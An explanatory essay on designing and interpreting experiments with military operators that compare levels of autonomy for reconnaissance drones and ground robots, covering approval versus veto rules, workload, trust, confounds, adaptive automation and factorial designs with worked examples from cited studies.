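# Experiments with military operators on levels of autonomy: design, sample size and what the results can support

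## Levels of autonomy, and the kinds of trial that study them

The level of autonomy is how much of a task a machine does without its operator, stated as concrete rules for who does what. Research papers often call it the "level of automation". An armed force that fields a drone or a ground robot has to choose this level, and military laboratories run experiments with operators to help it choose. The decisions behind these experiments are usually simple, such as whether one operator may supervise two vehicles instead of one, or whether the machine must wait for approval or may act on its own choice unless the operator vetoes it.

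*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of the supervisor's roles: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result for next time. The number of vehicles one person can manage depends on how much of this work each vehicle needs. The review cites an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) in which participants commanded missiles while messages kept interrupting them. Performance held steady with up to 16 missiles, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic controllers. Other researchers found lower limits for unmanned aircraft, and the limit often fell as each vehicle needed more manual control.

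Giving an operator more vehicles also involves a trade-off. Coovert, Prewett and colleagues (2010) gathered 18 studies in which operators controlled different numbers of robots, in *Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations*. In many of them, people with more robots completed more actions but made more targeting and navigation errors and tended to react more slowly. One robot per operator was best for errors and reaction time. Participants ranged from students to aviation professionals, so the pattern is a general one about human attention, and its size for soldiers is uncertain. The results could support different choices depending on whether a commander's priority is to search more road per hour or to avoid missing a truck.

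### The ten-level scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale of autonomy in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, their manipulator arms and their sensors. According to a book chapter available online from O'Reilly, people then commonly thought of a system as either automated or not, and the scale was meant to add steps in between. Critics later complained that it gave designers no guidance on its use, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended it to.

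One reconnaissance task can illustrate all ten steps. Suppose an operator sends a small drone along ten kilometres of road ahead of a convoy to find and report parked vehicles. The drone's software has just marked a shape under some trees that may be a truck. The drone could descend for a closer look, circle, send the image to the convoy or fly on. The middle column below follows the version of the scale printed by Chen and colleagues, who adapted it from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000).

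| Level | Who does what | On the road search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help; the operator makes every decision and takes every action | The operator chooses to circle and flies the circle by hand |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options | The screen lists all four options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen lists "descend" and "circle" |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The screen proposes circling; the operator flies it |
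| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The drone circles once the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | The computer gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | The drone circles after ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the operator as necessary | The drone circles and a notice appears |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the operator only if asked | The operator learns the reason for the circle only by querying the drone |
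| 9 | The computer acts and informs the operator only if its own program calls for it | A notice appears only if the software rates the event as important |
| 10 | The computer makes all decisions, acts, and ignores the operator | The drone circles, and no command from the control station changes that |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 replaces the operator's approval with a veto, so silence counts as consent. If the operator is looking at another screen, a level-5 drone waits for approval, but a level-6 drone goes ahead and circles.

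*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) summarises a University of Central Florida experiment that compared management by consent with management by exception. Participants supervised a simulated robot in a street where pedestrians crossed its path. For each scenario, the experimenters supplied rules of engagement, the command-issued rules on what soldiers may do in a given situation, and the robot's software used them to choose a response. Under management by consent, the robot always stopped, proposed a response, and waited for the operator to approve or change it. Under management by exception, the software's choice went ahead unless the operator overrode it. In a third condition, the software acted alone. The experimenters also set the software to choose correctly either 90% or 60% of the time.

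Management by exception gave the best results overall. When the software was 90% reliable, operators did only slightly worse than full autonomy, and when it was 60% reliable, they caught enough bad choices to do better than the software alone. Operators who had to approve every action were more likely to second-guess the software when it was right. This is decent evidence for letting software act unless an operator vetoes it, though it covers one type of decision at two levels of reliability, and both could differ in the field.

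The same level number can refer to different rules. *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Beer, Fisk and Rogers, reproduces the scale in a table that prints level 1 twice, so the veto rule appears at level 7 instead of 6. The paper also describes another ten-level scale, by Endsley and Kaber (1999), in which the machine acts at level 6 only if the human consents. "Level 6" can therefore mean that the drone waits for permission or that it acts unless the operator vetoes it. A trial plan that states the rule in words avoids this confusion, whether or not levels are a useful idea, which is disputed.

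### Four stages of a task

The 1978 scale deals mostly with choosing and carrying out actions, and has little on how a machine gathers or analyses information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

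On the road search, gathering information means aiming the camera and picking the next stretch of verge to scan. Analysis means interpreting the image, for example judging that a shape is probably a truck and was not there this morning. Choosing an action means deciding whether to circle, descend, report or fly on, and the ten levels in the table apply to this stage. Carrying out a decision to circle means flying the circle. A force might automate the camera and the flying almost completely, have software mark shapes for the operator to identify, and require approval before the drone leaves its route, so a single number cannot describe how autonomous the system is.

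Beer and colleagues explain that designers using the model first adjust a proposed level according to its effects on the operator, such as workload and situation awareness, and then according to the machine's reliability and the harm a bad outcome would do. They also note that the model gives little guidance on levels between "low" and "high" at each stage. An experimenter who wants a medium level therefore has to invent the rules for it.

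An earlier experiment by the Florida group, also in Barnes and colleagues' review, used a similar split. The researchers drove miniature robotic vehicles through a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city and divided the job into three steps, which were spotting a possible object and stopping, identifying the object, and choosing a response under the rules of engagement. In the manual condition, the operator did all three steps. In the autonomous condition, the machine did all three, but the operator could override the identification and the response. In the collaborative condition, the operator identified objects and the machine did the rest.

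Accuracy at spotting and stopping was 37% in the manual condition, 67% in the autonomous condition and 58% in the collaborative one. The gap between manual and automatic spotting is large. The gap between 67% and 58% is harder to interpret because the machine did the spotting in both conditions. It must come from chance or from some effect of the rest of the operator's job, so a nine-point difference is weak evidence. On identification and response combined, the collaborative condition did better than both others except when workload was high.

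Overriding the machine could do harm in this experiment, whereas the right to override helped in the pedestrian experiment. The two experiments had different override rules, and one used a physical model while the other used a computer simulation with a fixed error rate, so comparing them cannot show when an override is worth having.

### Workload, situation awareness, trust and reliance

Workload is the mental and physical demand a task places on the operator, rated by the operator or inferred from other measures. Chen and colleagues review a study in which Chen and Joyner (2009) had each participant work as a gunner, detecting and firing on targets, and then added a ground robot to look after and occasional messages to the crew. Performance dropped when several complex tasks overloaded the operator. A robot that drove itself most of the time let the operator concentrate on the hard parts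 and step in only when necessary.

The kind of mental demand on an operator matters as well as the amount. Coovert and colleagues use the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resource, such as vision. A gunner scanning for targets can therefore probably listen to a robot's report more easily than read one.

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening and what is about to happen. An operator with two drones has it if she knows which one is over the village and that the other will run low on battery before it finishes its leg. She can have it for one part of the job and lack it for another. In an experiment by Chen's group, operators supervised several robots with the help of RoboLeader, a software agent that proposed new routes. One version tended to raise false alarms and another tended to miss problems.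 Operators using the second version had to keep checking the map. They knew more about what was on it but did worse at scanning for targets.

Trust is the operator's stated or felt confidence in the machine, and reliance is whether the operator acts on its output. A sergeant may tell an interviewer that he distrusts the truck detector and still reroute the convoy around every shape it marks, because he has no time to check. Or he may praise the detector and ignore it. In the Florida pedestrian experiment, operators tended to trust the approve-first arrangement more than full autonomy, yet they performed worse under it, and Barnes and colleagues call trust "a poor predictor of performance". Operators may feel better when they make the final decision. On this evidence, a force that chose its level of autonomy by asking operators which one they trusted would have chosen the one with poorer performance.

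Relying too much on automation also causes problems. In a simulated fault-finding task by Manzey and colleagues (2008), described by Chen and colleagues, an automated aid improved performance overall, but about half the participants followed it when its diagnosis was wrong. At the highest level of autonomy, participants were also worse at resuming the task by hand. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels wherever operators need to keep their manual skills.

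### Kinds of trial, from the desktop to operations

Trials with operators run from cheap and artificial to expensive and real. Broadly, the experimenter gives up a little control at each step.

In a desktop simulation, the operator sits at an ordinary computer, and the vehicles, terrain and enemy are all software. The experimenter controls nearly everything, including the robot's speed, exactly when a pedestrian steps out, and how often the automation errs. Barnes and colleagues cite tighter control over vehicle speed and pedestrian crossings as the advantage of simulation in the pedestrian experiment. Holding a machine to 60% correct choices is also much easier in software than with a real robot. Desktop simulations lack weather, noise, fatigue and any real consequence of a mistake.

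A hardware-in-the-loop trial puts real equipment, such as the control station or the vehicle's computer, into a simulated world. The experimenter still writes the scenario, but the real equipment introduces delays and faults. A live-virtual trial mixes real vehicles with simulated ones on the same operator display. With one real drone and one simulated drone, an experimenter can study the step from one vehicle to two without buying or flying a second aircraft. The simulated drone follows the script, while wind and battery life affect the real one.

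A field experiment uses real equipment in representative terrain, but the experimenter still sets the experimental conditions. In one study at Fort Benning, the US Army's infantry centre, soldiers drove a small robot by hand and controlled its arm with spoken commands. Speech saved time and effort when they had to do both at once, but it worked badly for panning and tilting the arm, where a hand controller gives smoother movement. The experimenters chose the controls and tasks but could not keep the light or the ground constant.

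Even in the field, the experimenter's choices can determine the result. Another Fort Benning team tested telepresence, which combines stereo video with a camera that the operator steers to look around as if on the spot. In the first experiment, the tasks were fairly easy and telepresence did not significantly improve target detection, situation awareness or workload, although the soldiers preferred it. For the second, the researchers made detection harder and added three-dimensional sound to help locate targets. Telepresence then beat a helmet-mounted display with a joystick on speed, target identification and workload. Because both the task and the equipment changed, comparing the two experiments cannot show which change made the difference.

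An operational test is an official test in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions, so that an armed force can decide whether to field it. The test team picks the unit, the mission and the place, but the unit then largely fights its own way, so no two runs are alike. Real operations have no experimenter, so researchers have only records to study. If commanders give a second drone to their best operators, two-drone crews will do well in the logs, and nobody will be able to tell how much of that is due to the operators' skill and how much to the second drone.

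The order is rough. The 1/35-scale model city, for example, used real but tiny vehicles, so it belongs somewhere between the first two kinds. Realism also depends on who takes part, and a desktop simulation with experienced drone crews may represent wartime operators better than a field trial with students.

### Experiments and demonstrations

Any trial is an experiment if the experimenter sets at least two conditions to compare and randomly assigns operators to them, or randomizes the order in which each operator does them. Suppose sixteen sergeants take part in a trial that compares flying one drone with flying two. If they can choose, the confident ones will probably volunteer for two, and the result will mix the effect of confidence with that of the number of drones. If everyone flies one drone in the morning and two in the afternoon, the result will also reflect practice and tiredness.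 Randomizing the assignment or the order removes these links, because nothing about a sergeant then influences which condition he gets or when.

Many events called experiments lack one or both of these features. For example, a contractor brings two drones to a training area, one well-rehearsed operator supervises both, and the drones find every truck while visiting officers watch. This demonstration shows that one person can do the job at least once, on that ground, with that preparation. It cannot show whether two drones per operator are better than one, or whether a veto rule is safer than an approval rule, because nobody ran the alternative. The reasons for stopping there are understandable. There may be only one prototype, range time costs money, and the sponsor wants to see the system work rather than spend half the trial on a version he does not want to buy.

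Reviewers of the research exclude demonstrations. The workload review by Coovert and colleagues included only studies that experimentally compared operator performance between workload conditions, so a successful run with two robots and no comparison condition would not have qualified, however realistic the terrain. Demonstrations are still useful before an experiment, because one afternoon with one crew is enough to find a problem that would spoil every condition, such as a radio that drops out every few minutes.

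## Turning an operational decision into conditions that can be compared

Commanders rarely ask a question in a form that a trial can answer. For example, whether one operator can run two drones depends on how much the drones do by themselves, how busy the road is and how many missed trucks are acceptable. Before planning the trial, the team has to find out which decision depends on the answer, what the options are, which outcome matters most, and how big a difference in that outcome would change the commander's mind.

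Suppose a battalion runs the road search described earlier with one operator per drone, and each drone waits for approval before it leaves its route to circle a suspicious shape. The staff want to give every operator a second drone and free half the operators for other work. They suspect this will work only if the drones may circle without approval unless the operator vetoes it. The options are one drone with an approval rule, two drones with an approval rule, and two drones with a veto rule. A trial of only the first and last would cost less, but if the two-drone operators did badly, the team couldn't tell whether the second drone or the veto rule was the cause. Adding one drone with a veto rule, which the battalion has no plan to use, lets the team estimate the two effects separately.

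The staff then choose the main outcome to measure. If the search is meant to keep the convoy safe, this is probably the number of trucks missed, with the time taken as a secondary outcome. They should choose it before the trial, because a team that measures ten things will often find one on which its favourite option wins.

The commander also has to decide how large a difference matters. A team can ask whether the commander would still give each operator two drones if they missed one more truck in fifty, then one in twenty, then one in ten. The first loss the commander would refuse is roughly the smallest difference that would change the choice, and it depends on what the freed operators would do and how serious it is to miss a truck. The same figure later helps to set the margin of acceptable loss when the results come in. It is best to set the figure before then, because people who have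 just seen a three-point difference tend to decide that three points are important.

### Writing each level as a set of rules

Words such as "approval" and "veto" leave a lot open. For the road search, a trial plan might fill in the rules like this.

| | Approval condition | Veto condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the drone proposes | To circle any shape that its software scores as a probable truck | The same |
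| What it does by itself | Flies the route, and keeps flying it while a proposal is open | Flies the route, and circles when a countdown runs out |
| How long the operator has | Until the drone is 500 metres past the shape, when the proposal lapses | Ten seconds from a tone and a message on the screen |
| Two proposals at once | The second waits on the screen | The second countdown starts when the first ends |
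| Stopping a circle | The operator can send the drone back to its route at any time | The same |
| The radio link fails | The drone cancels open proposals and finishes the route | The same, and any countdown stops |

The matching rows are deliberate. If the veto drone also proposed more circles, or could not break one off, a difference in results between the conditions could not be attributed solely to who has to act first.

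The last row is easy to forget. If the countdown kept running through a radio failure, the drone would treat silence as consent from an operator who had no way to object, and for those few seconds it would be at level 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Methods of controlling a team of robots also differ in how well they work when messages are lost. In *Mixed Modes of Autonomy for Scalable Communication and Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, a scheme that combined central oversight with coordination among the robots lost performance gradually as communications failed, and it did not depend on a single controller. Two levels that perform equally well over a perfect link may therefore perform differently over a poor one, and a trial run only over a perfect link would not show the difference.

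Operators can only use a veto if the countdown gives them enough time to respond. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), sixteen young adults supervised one simulated drone and one simulated ground robot while answering radio messages. When the robot stopped and needed an instruction while the drone task was busy, they took an average of 3.84 seconds to respond if the radio task was easy and 5.85 seconds if it was hard. A five-second veto window would have been long enough for the average response with the easy radio task but too short with the hard one. Timing responses in a pilot run is a simple way to avoid this problem.

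Some systems also need a rule for when the machine asks for help. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes software for planning a relief convoy's route that tracks the risk to each part of the mission and may ask for human help when that risk passes a threshold the user has set. In a trial, the experimenter would have to set the same threshold for every operator. If operators chose their own, cautious ones would get more requests than bold ones and would no longer be in the same condition.

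### Four levels in a drone search

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) wrote their levels as rules of this kind. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves along possible convoy routes and photographed people on the ground. Participants had to label each person as friendly, enemy or neutral, then pick the route with no enemies on it. They completed four five-minute missions, one at each level, and the researchers rotated the order of the levels between participants.

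In the manual condition, the drones took the pictures and the participant chose every label. In the advice condition, a message suggested a label, which the participant had to select. In the consent condition, the software had already selected the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the software labelled the target and filed it as solved, and the participant could reopen it. This veto had no countdown. Rebensky and colleagues place it at level 7 of the ten-level scale, whereas the veto in the road search is at level 6.

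| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Wrong route chosen (of 41 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

Participants were more accurate and had less workload and stress under consent and veto than under manual and advice. Rebensky and colleagues found no significant difference on these measures between manual and advice, or between consent and veto. The improvement therefore appeared only once participants no longer had to enter the label. Participants corrected fewer of the software's mistakes under veto than under consent, and the researchers conclude that consent was the best of the four for this kind of mission. They add that advice might suit a riskier decision such as a missile strike.

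For a commander, the gap of just under five percentage points between consent and manual amounts to about one target per mission. The gap between consent and veto is about a tenth of a target. The drones missed two of 26 targets in each mission and mislabelled two of the 24 they found, so without an operator they would have got 22 right, or 85%. If the researchers scored participants out of the same 26, people in the veto condition got roughly one more target right than the software would have alone. The study had no software-alone condition to measure this directly.

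The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. The mission was to find a safe road, and advice did best on that measure, with no wrong routes, but it was no better than manual on target accuracy. Four wrong routes against none is weak evidence, though, because if the two conditions were really equal, four differing results would all favour the same condition about one time in eight. A force that cared mainly about the route would need a trial with many more route decisions.

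The sample also limits what a military reader can take from the study. Forty-nine people recruited by email, flyers and social media took part, and just over half of those in the analysis had no experience with drones. The researchers excluded two people for weak English and six because their trust ratings, or the number of pictures they took by hand, were far from the average. Taking pictures by hand was the study's measure of distrust, so excluding those six may have removed the people who distrusted the drones most.

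### What changes along with autonomy

A confound is something that changes together with the autonomy level, so either could have caused a difference in the results. Rebensky and colleagues' study has at least two. The first is wording. Under advice, the message was that a drone "thinks" a target is friendly, while under consent it was that the drone had "marked" the target. The researchers suggest that this wording may explain why participants took the most pictures by hand under advice. The second is practice. Participants saw slides and videos of all four levels, but their only practice mission was in the manual condition. That should have favoured manual, which still had the lowest accuracy, so practice cannot explain why consent and veto did best. It could have made advice look worse than it would with trained people.

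Time can also be a confound. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several years of US Air Force simulations, one of which compared three ways of switching an operator's view from one drone's camera to another's. In the first, the picture switched directly. In the second, the view flew out to about 12,000 feet over the new drone, and the operator looked around for as long as needed, then pressed a button to fly in. The third ran the same sequence automatically, with two seconds at the high view. The results favoured letting the operator control the high view. But operators who control it can also look for longer, and Ruff and Calhoun note that a longer pause in the automatic version might do just as well. Adding a fourth condition, automatic with a pause as long as operators typically choose, would separate the effect of control from that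 of viewing time.

Designers often change a robot's display along with its software, and the effect of the display can then be mistaken for an effect of autonomy. In *Scaling Robotic Displays*, officer candidates at Fort Benning drove a ground robot using either a handheld screen or a helmet-mounted one. With the handheld they finished the course faster, made fewer driving errors and went off course less often. If a force tested its old robot on the helmet display against a more autonomous robot on the handheld, the new robot could do better because of the screen alone. Controllers should also be kept the same. Pettitt, Redden and Carstens studied how they affect remote driving at Fort Benning in *Scalability of robotic controllers* (2008), and in 2010 the same three researchers and Pacis studied progressive levels of autonomy in robotic reconnaissance. A team that settles the controller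 first can keep it the same when it varies autonomy. The display cannot always stay the same, since a veto rule needs a countdown on the screen and an approval rule does not. The trial then compares two combinations of rule and display, and the team should describe them that way.

Keeping reliability constant can hide what a force most needs to know. Rebensky and colleagues held their drones at about 92% at every level and told participants to expect roughly 90%, which makes the levels comparable at that reliability. In the Air Force simulations, the researchers instead varied how often an automatic route planner was right. At the high level of autonomy, operators became complacent and missed a planning error that followed a run of good routes, while at the low level the planner's reliability mattered less. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the setting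 of another. A sensible rule is to fix what the force will control when it fields the system, such as the display and the training course, and to vary what it cannot control, such as how well the software recognises trucks in a new country.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to fix or vary the number of vehicles. Rebensky and colleagues used four drones throughout because earlier work suggested that people start to struggle at three or more, and they wanted differences between the levels of autonomy to be visible. An experiment meant to help a battalion choose between one drone and two has to vary the number.

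If operators chose their own level, the results would reflect their personalities as well as the level, just as the results would reflect the sergeants' confidence if they chose their number of drones. In another of the Air Force experiments, participants could change the level of an image-checking task whenever they liked. Highly extraverted people tended to pick the highest level, where the automation went ahead unless they vetoed it, and less extraverted people tended to pick the level that needed their consent.

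### Automation that adapts to the operator

Some systems change their level of autonomy during a mission, for instance by switching on an aid when the operator falls behind. A trial of such a system needs a condition with a simpler aid that is always on, as well as a manual condition. Otherwise, if operators do better with the adaptive aid than with none, the improvement may come from having any aid at all.

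Parasuraman and colleagues designed their main experiment around this problem. Sixteen new participants, again young adults, flew twelve five-minute missions each. They identified targets from the drone, redirected the ground robot, answered to their radio call sign and pressed the space bar when an icon on the map moved. The icon task tested their situation awareness throughout the mission. In the manual condition, participants had no aid. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon changes. Each condition included an easy and a hard version of the radio task.

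In the second half of the missions, participants noticed 42.9% of the changes with the static aid and 57.8% with the adaptive one, both well above the manual condition. They rated their workload at 42.5 out of 100 in the manual condition, 32.5 with the static aid and 23.8 with the adaptive one. The paper reports that participants noticed 54% more changes with the adaptive aid than with the static one in one place and 34% more in another, but its averages give 35%.

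This is weak evidence for adaptive aid, because the aid switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. In those 60, participants got the same aid at the same moment as in the static condition, so the benefit cannot have come from withholding help from people who did not need it. The benefit could be due to chance or to some difference between the conditions that the paper does not describe. The 50% threshold was too high. In the earlier baseline experiment, participants had noticed between 9% and 44% of the changes, depending on the condition, so nearly everybody would fall below it. A threshold near the middle of the baseline scores would have switched the aid on for some people and not for others, as the experiment needed.

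Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that the aid evened out performance, because thirteen people who received it in the easy version caught up with the three who did not. But four icon changes are a very short test, and some of the three probably had a lucky first half, so their scores would have fallen back towards the average anyway.

Comparing adaptive automation with a fixed level may not show why the adaptive version does better. In the Air Force simulations, adaptive automation beat a fixed level on the image-checking task, but Ruff and Calhoun point out that any change of level may make people more alert. They report a test with 24 participants in which the level changed according to performance for one group and at timed intervals for the other, at a rate taken from an earlier study. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. With so few people, this is weak evidence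 that timing is irrelevant. The group whose level followed performance also had more changes, so the groups differed in the number of changes as well as their timing.

Ruff and Calhoun recommend a yoked control, in which each adaptive operator is paired with a partner who gets the same changes at the same moments, regardless of the partner's own performance. Both then have the same amount of automation and the same number of changes, but only the adaptive operator gets the changes when he needs them. Yoking also controls for drift in the level of automation. In the first Air Force version, the level was raised more often than it was lowered, and a group that drifts upwards gets more automation as well as better-timed automation.

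A change in the level of autonomy can be triggered by task load instead of the operator's score. *Adaptive Automation Effects On Operator Performance During A Reconnaissance Mission* describes a simulated ground robot that worked this way. The two control conditions were remote driving throughout and semi-autonomous driving throughout. Using both controls is worth copying, because an adaptive system that beats only the worse setting has no advantage over leaving the better one on.

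### Whether to use levels at all

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought that levels focused attention on the machine rather than on the work the machine and operator do together, and that they gave the false impression that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. It wanted designers to specify which mental tasks go to the person and which to the computer, and to let that division change with the phase of the mission and with who is in command.

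The argument among researchers was sharpest in 2018, in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber argued that levels-of-automation frameworks rest on assumptions that researchers have taken for granted, and that they predict operators' performance too poorly to guide design. Mica Endsley, with whom he had published a ten-level scale in 1999, replied that the level of automation remains a key design choice because it affects how well people understand a system and cope when it fails.

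The two sides lead to different experiments. Someone who follows Endsley will take one function, such as choosing whether to circle, and test several steps from manual to automatic. Because the steps are ordered, the results can show whether performance rises steadily, levels off or peaks in the middle. Someone who follows the board will compare conditions that differ in which function is handed over. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) did this in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*. They found that navigation limited people who searched with several robots, so they recommended automating navigation and leaving the search for targets to the operator. Comparing levels of automation for target search alone would not have led to that advice.

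In the Air Force simulations, participants assigned new tasks to drones and then rerouted them, with a low or high level of autonomy for each job. They worked faster when both jobs were at a similar level than when one was high and the other low. A follow-up pointed to mode errors, in which operators act on a wrong belief about what the automation is doing. These effects matter to designers, but Ruff and Calhoun also ask what makes a level on one task equal to a level on another, and they have no answer. For example, choosing from a list of drone assignments may take far more thought than choosing from a list of routes.

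A trial team is safest defining its conditions by their rules instead of their level numbers. In Rebensky and colleagues' study, the results for levels 1, 4, 5 and 7 fell into two groups, which a straight line through the four numbers would have hidden. The analyst should treat the conditions as separate categories and claim an order only if the rules differ in a single respect, such as the length of a countdown. The team can choose functions first, as the board recommends, and then test two or three rules within the function that causes the most trouble.

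### Checking that operators experienced the levels as planned

Operators do not always use a level of autonomy as the experiment defines it. One of Rebensky and colleagues' participants wrote that the advice condition "still feels like manual" because they still checked every picture. Another felt rushed under veto and needed to go back and confirm, so for that person the veto condition worked like a consent condition. Rebensky and colleagues collected these comments but did not formally check how participants understood or used each level.

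Before each run, the experimenter can ask the operator what the drone will do if nobody touches the controls for a minute, and explain again if the answer is wrong. During the run, the computer can log how often the operator had a chance to veto, how often he used it, and how many countdowns ran out while he was looking at another window. The drone simulation already marked every target a participant opened as "reviewed", and those marks could have shown how many veto decisions anyone had looked at. For an adaptive system, the log should include every change of level. Readers could see how little the adaptive and static conditions differed only because Parasuraman and colleagues reported how often their aid failed to switch on.

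The other factors need checking too. In one of the Air Force experiments, participants reported fairly low workload, which made it hard to say how the findings would apply to busy operators, so the researchers ran it again with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues ran a baseline experiment for the same purpose. In it, the harder radio task unexpectedly made people slightly faster at identifying drone targets (1.48 seconds against 1.56), which the researchers could not explain.

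Some operators will fail these checks. It is better to keep them in the main comparison, in the condition the experimenter assigned, and to report separate results for the operators who used the level as intended. Those who ignored the veto button may be the busiest or the most trusting, and excluding them would make the veto condition look better than it is. A battalion deciding whether to field a veto also needs to know if half the operators never use it.

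## Laying out the factorial design

Once a team has written the rules for each level of autonomy, it has to decide what else to vary. The battalion's choice between an approval rule and a veto rule may depend on how busy the road is, how often the software is right and how many drones each operator has. A factor is anything the experimenter varies, and a condition is one combination of settings. A factorial design tests every level of autonomy at every setting of the other factors, so the team can check whether the best level on a quiet road is still the best on a busy one.

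### Main effects and interactions

Suppose the battalion compares three levels on the road search: manual, approval and veto. On a slow road the software marks a shape every two minutes, and on a fast one every twenty seconds. The table gives the percentage of trucks found, using invented numbers.

| | Slow tempo | Fast tempo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 88 | 60 | 74 |
| Approval | 93 | 75 | 84 |
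| Veto | 86 | 84 | 85 |
| Average | 89 | 73 | 81 |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the settings of the others. Operators find 89% of trucks on slow roads and 73% on fast ones, so the main effect of tempo is 16 percentage points. Among the levels of autonomy, manual is clearly worst, and the other two differ by one point.

The table also shows an interaction, because the effect of the rule depends on the tempo. Switching from approval to veto loses 7 points at the slow tempo and gains 9 at the fast one. The one-point difference in the last column is the average of these effects and doesn't describe either road. Researchers who tested only one tempo would have recommended approval if it was slow and veto if it was fast.

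The averages also depend on the mix of conditions the experimenter chooses. This table gives the two tempos equal weight, but if four searches in five are on slow roads, operators find about 89% of trucks overall under approval and about 86% under veto. A battalion that can switch rules could use approval on slow roads and veto on busy ones.

Some interactions change only the size of an effect. Suppose an aid cuts missed trucks from 20% to 10% on a busy road and from 4% to 2% on a quiet one. The reduction is five times as large on the busy road in percentage points, but the aid halves the misses on both roads. So whether there is an interaction depends on the scale the analyst picks, and the aid is worth having either way. A reversal like the one between approval and veto remains under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order, so this kind of interaction should worry a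 commander most.

Varying factors together also makes better use of operators' time. In the six-condition design, every run helps both to estimate the effect of tempo and to compare the levels. Two separate trials, one comparing levels on a slow road and the other comparing tempos under the approval rule, would yield less information per run and would miss the reversal.

### Twelve conditions and the operator's day

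Each added factor multiplies the number of conditions. If the team adds software reliability as a third factor, with the software right 90% or 60% of the time, the design has 3 levels of autonomy × 2 tempos × 2 reliabilities, or 12 conditions. If each takes 20 minutes, an operator who does all 12 spends 4 hours on runs alone.

The session would last much longer than that. In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission*, Chen, Drexler and colleagues gave each participant four missions of up to 20 minutes, and the whole experiment took about three and a half hours, including ability tests, training and heart-monitor calibration. With the same overhead, the 12-condition design would take more than six hours, and the later missions would partly measure participants' endurance.

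One solution is to make reliability a between-operator factor, so that half the operators see only the 90% software and the other half only the 60% software. Each person then does 6 runs, which take 2 hours. Reliability is a good choice for this because someone who has just watched the software get four shapes in ten wrong will probably go on doubting it when it improves. The split also matches field use, where soldiers usually work with one version of the software for months.

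If each operator works at only one reliability, the team needs twice as many operators to get the same number of runs in each condition. The comparison between the two reliabilities also becomes less precise, because it includes the differences between two groups of people. The estimate of the interaction between autonomy and reliability loses less precision, because each operator still works under both approval and veto. The team can calculate the difference between the two rules for each person and then compare those differences between the groups. Someone who is good at spotting trucks is good under both rules, so that advantage cancels out.

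### Chen and colleagues' mixed design

A mixed design has both within-operator and between-operator factors. Chen and colleagues ran one in 2008 with 64 students from the University of Central Florida and the US Military Academy. Each supervised a simulated ground robot that travelled through a town to four checkpoints, looking for enemy soldiers.

Both within-operator factors were forms of autonomy. In half the missions the robot followed its route by itself; in the other half the participant drove it with a joystick. In half the missions a target-recognition aid panned the camera at each checkpoint and listed the people it found, friendly and enemy; in the other half the participant positioned the robot and searched.

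The between-operator factors were two extra tasks. Some students listened to radio messages and reported whether they had heard their call sign. Some watched four gauges and pressed a button when one went out of range. The combinations made four groups: robot only, robot and radio, robot and gauges, and all three. If all four factors had been within-operator, each student would have had to complete 16 missions, which would have taken more than five hours.

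The target-recognition aid had no significant main effect on the share of targets found at the checkpoints, but it interacted with the radio task. The averages below combine cells from the paper's tables.

| | With the aid | Without the aid | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, with radio task | 90% | 82% | 8 points more |
| Targets found, no radio task | 86% | 89% | 3 points fewer |
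| Workload, robot drives itself | 48 | 54 | 6 points less |
| Workload, participant drives | 58 | 60 | 2 points less |

The aid helped people detect targets if they were also listening to the radio, but the others did slightly worse with it than without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the radio task competed with the search for attention. The aid also reduced workload, scored out of 100, whether or not the robot drove itself, but the reduction was larger when it did. The target result matters more to a force buying the aid, which would use it to decide which crews should get one.

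However, that result is fairly weak. Chance alone would produce an interaction at least this large about 3% of the time. Four two-level factors have 15 main effects and interactions, and testing all 15 at the usual 5% threshold gives roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm even if none of the effects is real. The finding would be much more convincing if the researchers had said in advance that they were looking for it. The main effect of driving on workload is far stronger and agrees with earlier studies.

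The workload scores also show that effects are harder to detect when a factor varies between operators. Participants with the radio task rated their workload about 6.5 points higher than those without it, but the researchers did not report this difference as significant. The aid changed workload by only about 4 points, yet that effect was significant because each participant rated missions both with and without the aid, whereas the radio comparison was between different people, some of whom give high ratings to everything.

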